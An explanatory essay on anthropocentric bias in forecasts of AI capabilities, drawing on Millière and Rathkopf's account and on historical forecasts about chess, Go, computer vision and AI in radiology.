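# Anthropocentric Bias in Forecasts of AI Capabilities

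## What is anthropocentric bias, and how can it mislead a forecast?

Anthropocentric bias, in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), means judging or predicting a machine's abilities by human standards without good reason to think those standards fit. AI forecasters have had many chances to make this mistake because they have mostly framed their questions in human terms. Surveys ask researchers when machines will do most jobs as well as a typical person. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release announcing a large review of the field, also describes the progress of 2025 in human terms, citing gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, science scores above those of experts with doctorates, and software tasks that would take a human programmer several hours.

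A human yardstick is any measure of AI that takes its unit, scale or target from people. Such a measure suits some questions. For example, an employer who wants to know whether a program can do a bookkeeper's work has good reason to compare it with a bookkeeper. But when a forecaster uses a human comparison for a question it does not suit, the predicted date can be years too early or too late.

### Anthropocentric and anthropomorphic bias

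In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast anthropocentric bias with the better-known anthropomorphic bias. Anthropomorphic bias means attributing human qualities to a machine without justification, as when someone takes a chatbot's apology for remorse. Anthropocentric bias means holding the machine to a human standard without justification and, in their account, also refusing to credit it with any real competence that differs from ours. The paper, since published in *Computational Linguistics* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026), is about large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language of their own.

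Millière and Rathkopf base their argument on the distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models allow almost only for the first, suspecting that a good score is a trick but accepting a bad score as proof of inability. The two philosophers think this habit grew out of a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism.

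Anthropomorphism is common, at least in the wording of papers. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) used a language model to estimate, sentence by sentence, whether "he" or "she" would replace a word such as "model" more naturally than "it" would in 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024. The share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on LLMs. This measures grammar, and a researcher who writes that a model "understands" may not believe that it does. Ibrahim and Cheng also consider it anthropomorphic to assume that models should take tests written for people. Under the definitions used here, that assumption is anthropocentric, because it applies a human standard to the machine without necessarily attributing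 any human quality to it.

### Auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of the bias. One, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability tested, when an unrelated obstacle may have caused the failure. One of their examples concerns grammar. In "the keys that the man near the doors holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys". In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. A forecaster who concluded from the 2022 result that models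 lacked this ability would have predicted a future date for something they could already do.

Too little computing time can also hide a competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model filling in a blank in a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for their jars. The blank stood for the oversized object. After a few internal steps, the model's leading answer was "jars", which is wrong. With more steps, its leading answer was "glow sticks".

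One can overuse this defense. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLMs matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which LLMs do badly without a tool for running code, and that counting isn't part of analogy. The disagreement is over whether the failure comes from the same mechanism that produces the successes or from another part of the system, and a test score alone cannot settle that. If an obstacle such as poor counting remains when people use the system, the hidden competence does them little good, so a forecast of what the system will accomplish should account for the obstacle.

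Mechanistic chauvinism is the dismissal of a successful method because people do not use it. Suppose a model learns a general procedure for addition that differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf hold that the model is competent at addition, since the procedure works on sums it has never met. A giant lookup table of memorized sums would not be competent, because it fails on any sum outside the table. The dividing line is generality, and resemblance to human thinking does not come into it. Someone who expects no real progress until machines reason as we do will therefore tend to set dates too late. (In an earlier workshop version, *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, the same two philosophers called the two forms Type-I and Type-II.)

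One objection is that human thinking is the only standard available, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and LLMs learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. They would use those abilities to guide the search without making them a condition of success, and would revise the list of abilities as researchers learn how the models work.

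### Benchmarks and human baselines

Sometimes people do not meet the standard either. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. In grammar tests, for instance, a researcher might demand near-perfect accuracy from a neural network while dismissing human mistakes as slips.

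Researchers can correct for this bias by testing people on the same tasks as AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. A human baseline is the score or time that a stated group of people achieved on those tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system.

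*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports of benchmarks for systems that handle both images and text, and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit for the human participants, and only one stated the screen resolution. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, therefore warns against treating a single old human score as "a fixed species-level constant". When a forecaster writes that a system will pass "human performance" in a given year, the threshold may be the average score of a few people whose working conditions nobody recorded.

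### The yardstick as target

Costa points out that a forecast that gives a date needs a target, a quantity that tracks progress toward the target, and a rule for deciding when it has been reached. Forecasters most visibly use human ability as the target, in questions such as "When will AI be human-level?"

The usual name for that target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001. Definitions have since multiplied, and in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AGI "a family of related concepts". Some definitions require the level of a typical worker, others that of a well-educated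 adult or of the best professionals in every field. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties and distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Even within this one framework, a journalist could call either system human-level.

The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to deployment, which they think the second question includes. They also report that different wordings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

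A forecast of human-level AI is too late for an ability that requires much less than the full range of human skills. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology may come before AGI on any definition. An official who took 2047 as the year to be ready for machines that can break into computer networks could prepare too late, because that date is for a far broader ability. A forecast of AGI can also be too early for abilities that require more than the forecast's definition of AGI does. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, put AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, but its questions need criteria that somebody can check, and these are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. A company that read 2033 as the year when machines could replace its staff might therefore expect them too soon.

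### The yardstick as a scale of difficulty

A forecaster may choose a target that has nothing to do with people and still assume that machines will manage the tasks people find easy before the ones people find hard. Forecasters use this assumption, called human projection, to predict the order in which capabilities will arrive and often the rough dates as well.

In 2025, leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems, which almost no one can solve, but according to the release that AAP carried, they still failed at some tasks that look simple. A forecaster who assumed that tasks harder for people are also harder for AI would have predicted success too early on the simple tasks and too late on the olympiad problems. Because this assumption causes errors in both directions, a forecaster cannot correct for it by moving every date the same way.

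### The yardstick as a single ruler

People also describe AI's current abilities on a human scale, as in "AI is at the level of a student". This description is informative when applied to a person, because a student who can pass a calculus exam can usually also remember the previous day's lesson. An AI system may be able to do one but not the other. Researchers call this mix of strengths and gaps a jagged capability profile.

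*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult. It divides that adult's abilities into ten parts worth 10 points each and adds up the points. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and its successor GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Suppose a forecaster treats the total as a measure of progress towards AGI and draws a straight line through the two scores. The line rises 15 points a year, so the forecast is that AI will gain the remaining 43 points in a little under three years and match the educated adult in 2028.

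The parts changed differently from the total. Mathematics rose from 4 points in 2023 to the full 10 in 2025, so for mathematics the date of 2028 is three years late. Long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, scored 0 in both years. A line through those two scores never reaches 10, and 2028 could well be too early. Hendrycks and colleagues draw no such line. They publish the separate scores beside the total, and two points are a poor basis for a trend. Still, the scores show how a forecaster who keeps only the total can go wrong by applying its date to every part.

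Anthropocentric bias can make a forecast too late or too early. The two forms that Millière and Rathkopf describe both lead people to underrate machines, so forecasters who commit them will usually predict dates that are too late. Forecasters who assume that a machine that does well on a human exam also has the other abilities a person with that result would have will overrate it and predict dates that are too early.

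### When is the yardstick to blame?

An AI forecast that mentions people may be wrong for reasons other than measuring AI against humans. To show that this comparison caused the error, one must show that the forecaster relied on it, that the forecast was wrong, and that a forecast of the same thing without it would have been more accurate.

For dates, the comparison is a subtraction. Let T be the year in which the event happened, H the year the forecaster gave with the yardstick, and N the year the same forecaster would have given without it. The error that the yardstick added is

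|H − T| − |N − T|.

Suppose a forecaster predicted an event for 2040 and it happened in 2025, an error of 15 years. If the forecaster would have said 2030 without the human yardstick, the yardstick added ten years to the error, and the other five have a different cause. If the forecaster would have said 2045 without it, the yardstick reduced the error by five years.

Each condition can fail in practice. A forecaster may put "human-level" in the headline but derive the date from spending on computer chips, in which case the yardstick did not affect the date. Sarma and colleagues describe a habit, visible in a limited set of old predictions, of placing AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when the prediction is made. A forecaster with that habit could miss by just as much without any human comparison. The requirement that both forecasts concern the same thing matters most where the yardstick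 is the target. Replacing "human-level AI" with an easier event gives an earlier date, but this doesn't show that the yardstick misled the forecaster, because the two dates are for different events. A fair comparison tests whether the date for human-level AI was a worse guide than some other method to what the user of the forecast wanted to know, such as when machines will be able to break into networks.

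The forecast without the yardstick is the hardest part to supply, since usually nobody wrote one down. The best substitute is a rival prediction from the same period, such as one that extended a trend in test scores. A rival constructed afterwards benefits from hindsight, and there is little data for constructing one. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven have both a public estimate of training compute and a measured task time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. Forecasts of AGI are of little use here because so few have come due, whereas predictions about chess and Go are older and their outcomes are known.

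## Why were forecasts about chess and Go wrong?

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Forecasters had been writing about both events for decades. Some expected them far too soon and others far too late. Many gave their reasons, so we can check their reasoning as well as their dates.

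### Predictions of a machine chess champion

The best-known forecast came from the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In a 1957 talk, which *Operations Research* published the next year, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They also predicted that in "a visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length. The chess prediction was 30 years too early, but in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four ten-year predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology"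 and wrote that he would make them again.

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and that their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy won in 1978 by beating a program called Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

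Levy (1973) had already made a bolder forecast. He wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, doubted that a program would become an International Master before 2000, and thought an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". He was only just right about the extra ten years, because Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0 in December 1989. By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters. The electronic champion arrived 24 years after Levy's forecast.

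The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. At a press conference in January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought defeated the grandmaster Bent Larsen, as its builders reported in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Even in 1997 the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue "quite easily", he wrote in his contribution to *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). He added that the human's defeat had been inevitable sooner or later. Kasparov had told Deep Thought's builders in 1990 that a faster machine might beat other grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He too later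 wrote that computer superiority "had always been just a matter of time".

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs might come to beat anyone at chess, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. One of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

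### From champion play to general intelligence

Hofstadter's speculation fits an inference that people often made about chess without writing it out. Human chess champions draw on judgment, memory, imagination and planning, which are general abilities that people also use to follow an argument or organize a journey. People inferred that champion chess takes general intelligence, so a machine would need it too.

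The argument's premises may be true of people, but they describe only how people win and don't rule out another way. Mechanistic chauvinism, as Millière and Rathkopf describe it, means dismissing a non-human method that already works. The forecaster makes a similar mistake by overlooking such a method before it exists.

The assumption that champion-level chess requires general intelligence can produce errors in either direction. Forecasters who see chess programs improving will expect general intelligence to arrive at about the same time as the champion program, while those who see no general intelligence coming will expect no champion program.

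Simon and Newell made something like the optimistic error. They believed that researchers had the beginnings of a theory of how people solve problems by rules of thumb, and that programs built on it would master chess, theorems and music, and eventually everything else. In a 1958 history of chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon treated such programs as a sign of progress toward "complex and intelligent mechanisms" in general. But machines did not gain the other abilities when a program became chess champion. In 2020, 23 years after Deep Blue's victory, Conversable Economist still judged machines to be "a considerable distance" from the range of problems that Simon had described.

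Levy and Kasparov made the pessimistic error. Levy based his 1973 forecast on the "lack of conceptual progress" over two decades, which matters only if a champion program needs new concepts. Kasparov told Hsu and colleagues that human creativity and imagination, his own in particular, must triumph over "mere silicon and wire". His better argument was that the very best players could prepare for a machine's special weaknesses. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributes Kasparov's 1996 win over an earlier version of Deep Blue to this ability to step back from the game, but Kasparov still lost to Deep Blue the following year.

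### How search beat the champion

A chess program of this type starts from the current position and generates every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on. Programmers call a single move by one side a ply. When the program has gone as many plies deep as time allows, it scores each final position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up factors such as the value of the pieces and control of the center. It then works backward, choosing the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. This gives the best first move, assuming the opponent also plays well.

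A typical chess position offers about 38 moves, so each extra ply (one move by one player) that a program searches multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot change the result, cuts this factor to about six. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 points to a program's rating. According to Hsu and colleagues, the field had until then been dominated by an "emulation camp", which wanted computers to play as people do. The finding brought to the fore an "engineering camp", which thought human methods might not suit computers and sought faster machines.

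AI researchers were slow to accept that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. Marsland calls the idea counter-intuitive in *Computers, Chess, and Cognition* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990). He thinks the best evidence for it came in 1980, when the special-purpose machine Belle convincingly won a playoff for the computer world championship.

Deep Blue examined some 200 million chess positions a second. It couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, as Davis points out, or even what checkmate is. Hofstadter had speculated that superb chess required general abilities, but Deep Blue played it without any of them. Davis still shares Hofstadter's view that a system able to reason abstractly has far greater creative powers than one that cannot.

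Simon and Munakata dispute that Deep Blue won by speed alone. They note that the machine only doubled its speed between the 1996 and 1997 matches, which let it search only a fraction of a ply deeper, while grandmasters saw a marked change in how it played. Simon and Munakata attribute the improvement to better chess knowledge, such as valuing a bishop differently depending on the arrangement of the pawns. This is a good argument about one year's improvement, but it lends little support to the inference from chess to general intelligence, because knowing what a bishop is worth is of no use outside chess.

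### Go

Researchers were applying the same reasoning to Go before Deep Blue won. Marsland and Schaeffer expected Go to need more of a "knowledge-based approach" than chess had. In the preface to their book, Ken Thompson, who co-designed the chess machine Belle, hoped Go would succeed "where chess has failed" and do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics.

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that it might take even longer. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said that brute-force search was worthless for the game and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". The article itself predicted that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be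 a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". It thus made both errors, presenting such a victory as very distant and as evidence of general intelligence.

The technical case against search was sound. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess by the newspaper's count, so four moves lead to 1.6 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. The newspaper estimated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go. Cutting that to three minutes would take about 18 doublings of speed, or 36 years at one doubling every two years, which gives a date of 2033. Even then, the program would have had no good way to score the positions it reached. Counting pieces is a fair start in chess, but in Go a single stone can turn a large territory over to the other side, and experts judge the board by recognizing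 patterns that nobody knew how to write down as rules.

By about 2014 the gap had narrowed. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, the program Crazy Stone won a game against the strong amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut in a match without handicap, though Dickhut won the match. Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* in 2014 that beating a top professional might take another ten years. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and the top professional Lee Sedol five months later, about two years after Coulom's estimate. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

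AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from examples. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict likely moves, using positions from strong players' games, and then improved it through games against itself. It trained a second network to estimate which side would win from a given position. A tree search used the predicted moves to choose which lines to explore, and judged those lines by combining the second network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games. AlphaGo therefore did not have to examine most of the 200 moves, and its programmers did not have to write down what makes a position good.

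Fotland was therefore right that a Go program needed something like an expert's eye for patterns. Hut's hundred-year forecast may have gone wrong by assuming that only a generally intelligent system could have one, but Hut did not explain how he reached it. Simon and Munakata came close to the solution in 1997. They argued that human programmers could not supply all the patterns that hard problems require, and proposed that Deep Blue's successors learn from published games and from their own analyses. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version of AlphaGo that had learned only from games against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

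Coulom's much smaller error probably has a different explanation. He already had a program that played well without general intelligence, and he could hardly have foreseen the new method that arrived within two years.

### Forecasting from chess ratings

One group of chess forecasts did well, and it used a human yardstick. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another. If a player has rating A and the opponent has rating B, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

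E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76. The scale is based on games between people. A beginner has about 800 points and an average tournament player about 1500. A machine gets a rating on the same scale by playing people who already have one.

The figures that Hsu and colleagues published in 1990 are enough to forecast when a machine would match Kasparov. The best program's rating passed 2000 in 1979, and Deep Thought's rating was 2552 in the summer of 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. Kasparov's record rating was about 2900 on the same scale, 348 points higher, so the rating formula gives Deep Thought an expected score of 0.12 per game against him. At 50 points a year, the machine would match him seven years later, in 1997.

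The answer matches the year of Deep Blue's victory partly by luck. If Kasparov's rating had been 100 points higher or lower, the forecast would have moved by two years. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil made nearly the same calculation before the event. According to *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), he noted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), written between 1986 and 1989, that machines were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human play stayed roughly fixed, and projected that machines would overtake the best humans in 1998.

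Extending a straight line through chess ratings would have worked less well in earlier decades. In *Robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec rates a 1956 machine at 800 points. The program MacHack-6 reached about 1500, the level of an average tournament player, in 1966. A line through those two points climbs 70 points a year and reaches 2900 in 1986, 11 years too early. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also warns that the sources for such early ratings are unreliable.

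The accuracy of Kurzweil's forecast depends on what counts as overtaking the best human players. Deep Blue won one six-game match, and in the next few years champions drew matches with other programs. Coding Horror's *Chess* quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who looked at the ratings after Kasparov's two draws in 2003 and saw "no sign that the top-200 players are losing ground". AI Impacts puts the date at 2006, when the best program was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the best human, was rated 2851. By that test, Kurzweil was eight years early. Sonas doubted whether machines would ever consistently beat the top players, but his doubts held up for only about three years, so using ratings did not guarantee a good forecast either.

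Still, Kurzweil did far better than Levy or Hofstadter, probably because an Elo rating depends only on results, not on whether a player wins by intuition or by checking 200 million positions a second. Kurzweil used human players for his scale and his target, but he did not have to assume anything about how a machine would reach that target. The trend also continued beyond the human range. By AI Impacts' figures, the best program gained 656 points between 2006 and 2020, or about 47 a year.

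### Errors with other causes

Simon and Newell's date for a computer chess champion was 30 years too early, and neglecting hardware may explain much of the error. They thought that "any large high-speed computer" of 1957 could show intuition and learning with the right program. Moravec estimates that the number of move sequences a chess machine could explore grew ten-millionfold between 1956 and 1997. If each extra ply multiplies the number of sequences by six, that growth allows a search nine plies deeper, which at 200 rating points per ply adds 1,800 points. Machines gained about 1,900 points in those years, so faster search could account for nearly all of the gain, though the 200-point rule may not hold at every depth. At the same average pace, ten years would have brought a fiftyfold increase in sequences, or about 440 points. That would have raised a program playing at beginner level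 to roughly 1,250, far below any champion.

Marsland and Schaeffer blame the failure on grossly underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. This too could explain the early date, because Simon and Newell meant to reach the championship by modeling human thought. But inadequate hardware could have made their forecast wrong even if they had been right about psychology. Nobody published a competing forecast based on trends in 1957, so there is no way to calculate how much of the 30-year error came from judging machines by human standards.

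Deep Thought's builders erred for reasons unrelated to human thinking. In 1990 they planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, and thought it might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992". Deep Blue beat him in 1997, running at a fifth of the planned speed. They also expected too much from speed. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as the Deep Thought of 1990. By their rule relating speed to rating, it should have been rated about 300 points above Kasparov and scored about five out of six in the match. It scored 3½, although six games are too few to measure strength precisely.

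Chess was also a poor guide to the speed of progress in the rest of AI because chess programs had far more computing power. According to Moravec's *AI's Sudden Boil*, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved to cheaper machines as prices fell. Chess was the main exception. Because the game was prestigious, large computer companies lent their most powerful machines to chess projects, and researchers built special hardware for it.

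## Why were forecasts about vision and language wrong?

Chess takes most people years to learn, but nearly everyone can name the objects in a room or follow a conversation without trying. Researchers have also misjudged how soon machines would match these everyday abilities. Their forecasts about vision have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1966, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hoped to build a significant part of a visual system over a summer. In 2012, a researcher wrote that machines were nowhere near understanding a single photograph. In 2016, a pioneer of neural networks thought machines would soon read medical scans so well that hospitals should stop training people to do it. Most of the well-known forecasts about language were too pessimistic, though Alan Turing's was too optimistic.

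### From a summer project to a single photograph

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out MIT's plan for summer workers to write programs that divided a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". Further programs would describe the shape and surface of each region. The last step was naming the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. Computers did not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

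The usual explanation is that the MIT group took seeing to be simple because people do it without effort. This is plausible, since a person separates a cup from the table behind it without noticing any work, but Papert's summary of the plan does not confirm it. Papert wrote that the task was chosen partly because individuals could work on its pieces independently. He also warned that separating objects from background would require "considerable analysis of shape and surface properties".

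By October 2012, optimism had given way to pessimism, at least for Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), he discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself in a hallway while President Obama, behind him, presses a foot on the scale and colleagues laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to tell real people from their reflections in the mirrors, know that a scale measures force, realize that the man cannot see the foot, and expect the reading to confuse him a few seconds later. Researchers were then testing their systems on tasks such as choosing one label for a whole image. Karpathy doubted that much more data and a few better techniques would enable computers to understand the photograph, and thought they might also need bodies and years of experience in the world.

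Karpathy was right that understanding the picture takes a great deal of knowledge, but he was too pessimistic about where a machine could get it. In March 2023 OpenAI presented GPT-4, which had learned from text and images and had no body, and showed it explaining why a picture of a phone plugged into a bulky monitor connector is funny. One example proves little about photographs in general. The photograph Karpathy used is no longer a good test, because his post explains the joke and a newer model may have been trained on it.

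Karpathy gave no date, only "very, very far", so nobody can say how many years off he was. His premise is easier to judge. People learn about scales and embarrassment from their own experience, and he inferred that a machine would probably have to do the same. Forecasters had similarly assumed that a machine would have to win at chess the way people do. In Karpathy's case, this inference seems to have contributed to the error, because it led him to doubt the approach that later worked.

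### The one-second rule

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Andrew Ng (2016), who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, offered business executives a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. Such tasks included spotting suspicious behavior on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. Ng added that these tasks are often part of a larger process, and that a system needs a huge number of examples to learn from.

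This rule uses the time a person needs for a task to estimate how hard the task is for a machine. It has held up fairly well in at least one of Ng's examples, content moderation. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that machines make 94% of the moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Ng himself called the rule "highly imperfect" in a talk transcribed by Kras in *AI is the new electricity*.

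The rule is misleading if taken to mean that machines cannot do what takes people longer, which Ng did not claim. His article's table of what AI could already do listed quick judgments such as detecting a face, but also translating an English sentence into French, which takes a person well over a second. Still, the table was a poor guide to the next decade. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that it omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most prominent abilities nine years later.

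Erdil thinks forecasters went wrong by extrapolating from the systems of the day. In 2016 almost all recent progress came from programs that learned from labeled examples to turn an input into a simple response, and forecasters imagined better programs of the same kind. He finds the same mistake in an influential 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne, who expected computers to do relatively well where people could specify a problem precisely. Ng's article fits this explanation, since he started from what the input-to-response method could do and added the one-second rule as a summary. He would probably have left out the same things if he had never mentioned how long people take.

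### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years", a qualification that some later accounts omit.

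Gans, an economist who was in the room and found the argument compelling, distinguishes between the prediction that machines would take over the task of diagnosing from images and the advice to stop training people for the job.

Radiology remained a good career despite the advice against entering it. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a Yale study that counted 34,328 practicing radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The population grew nearly as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the number of radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports an average salary of $571,000 in 2025 and 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, of which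 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites official projections that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Hinton's prediction about the task held up better than his advice. In 2017, a year after he spoke, a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa explains that most such programs look for one condition in one type of image, and that their performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Radiologists, by contrast, have to notice any problem in a scan, including ones they weren't asked to look for.

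General-purpose models can try any image, but they started far behind radiologists. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of difficult cases, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* then reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro was the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees. A new version of the test has 200 cases and also measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points on it and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The two versions use different scoring, but the best model went from about a third of the radiologists' score to about three-quarters.

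Specialized training can make a large difference. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built for radiology, reports that no general-purpose model passed any of its mock British radiology exams. The radiology model's developers had an interest in that result and set a pass mark well above the one their own experts suggested. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (September 2026) reported on a paper in *Science* and called its system the world's first expert-level AI for general medical imaging. According to the same article, AI had not conquered radiology in the ten years since Hinton spoke. On this evidence, his five-year forecast for the task was too early. Ten years was much closer, though for some narrow tasks even five was too long.

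Hinton's advice also depended on the premise that anything that reads scans as well as a radiologist can do a radiologist's job. This is nearly true of people, because someone who reads scans that well has normally been through medical school and years of residency, and can also advise a surgeon or decide which scan a patient needs. A program may have learned only to read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, which found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

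That figure can be used to estimate roughly how much the premise contributed. If machines had taken over all the reading and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed 64% as many radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the rest of the work grew at the same rate, hospitals would have needed 0.64 × 1.25, or 80%, of the earlier number. So a forecaster who assumed perfect scan-reading machines but allowed for the other tasks should have expected perhaps a fifth of the jobs to disappear.

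But the number of radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years, and they still did most of the scan reading, so their other tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Other reasons were AI's accuracy outside the laboratory, the law and insurance. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals, who thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", and argues against that view.

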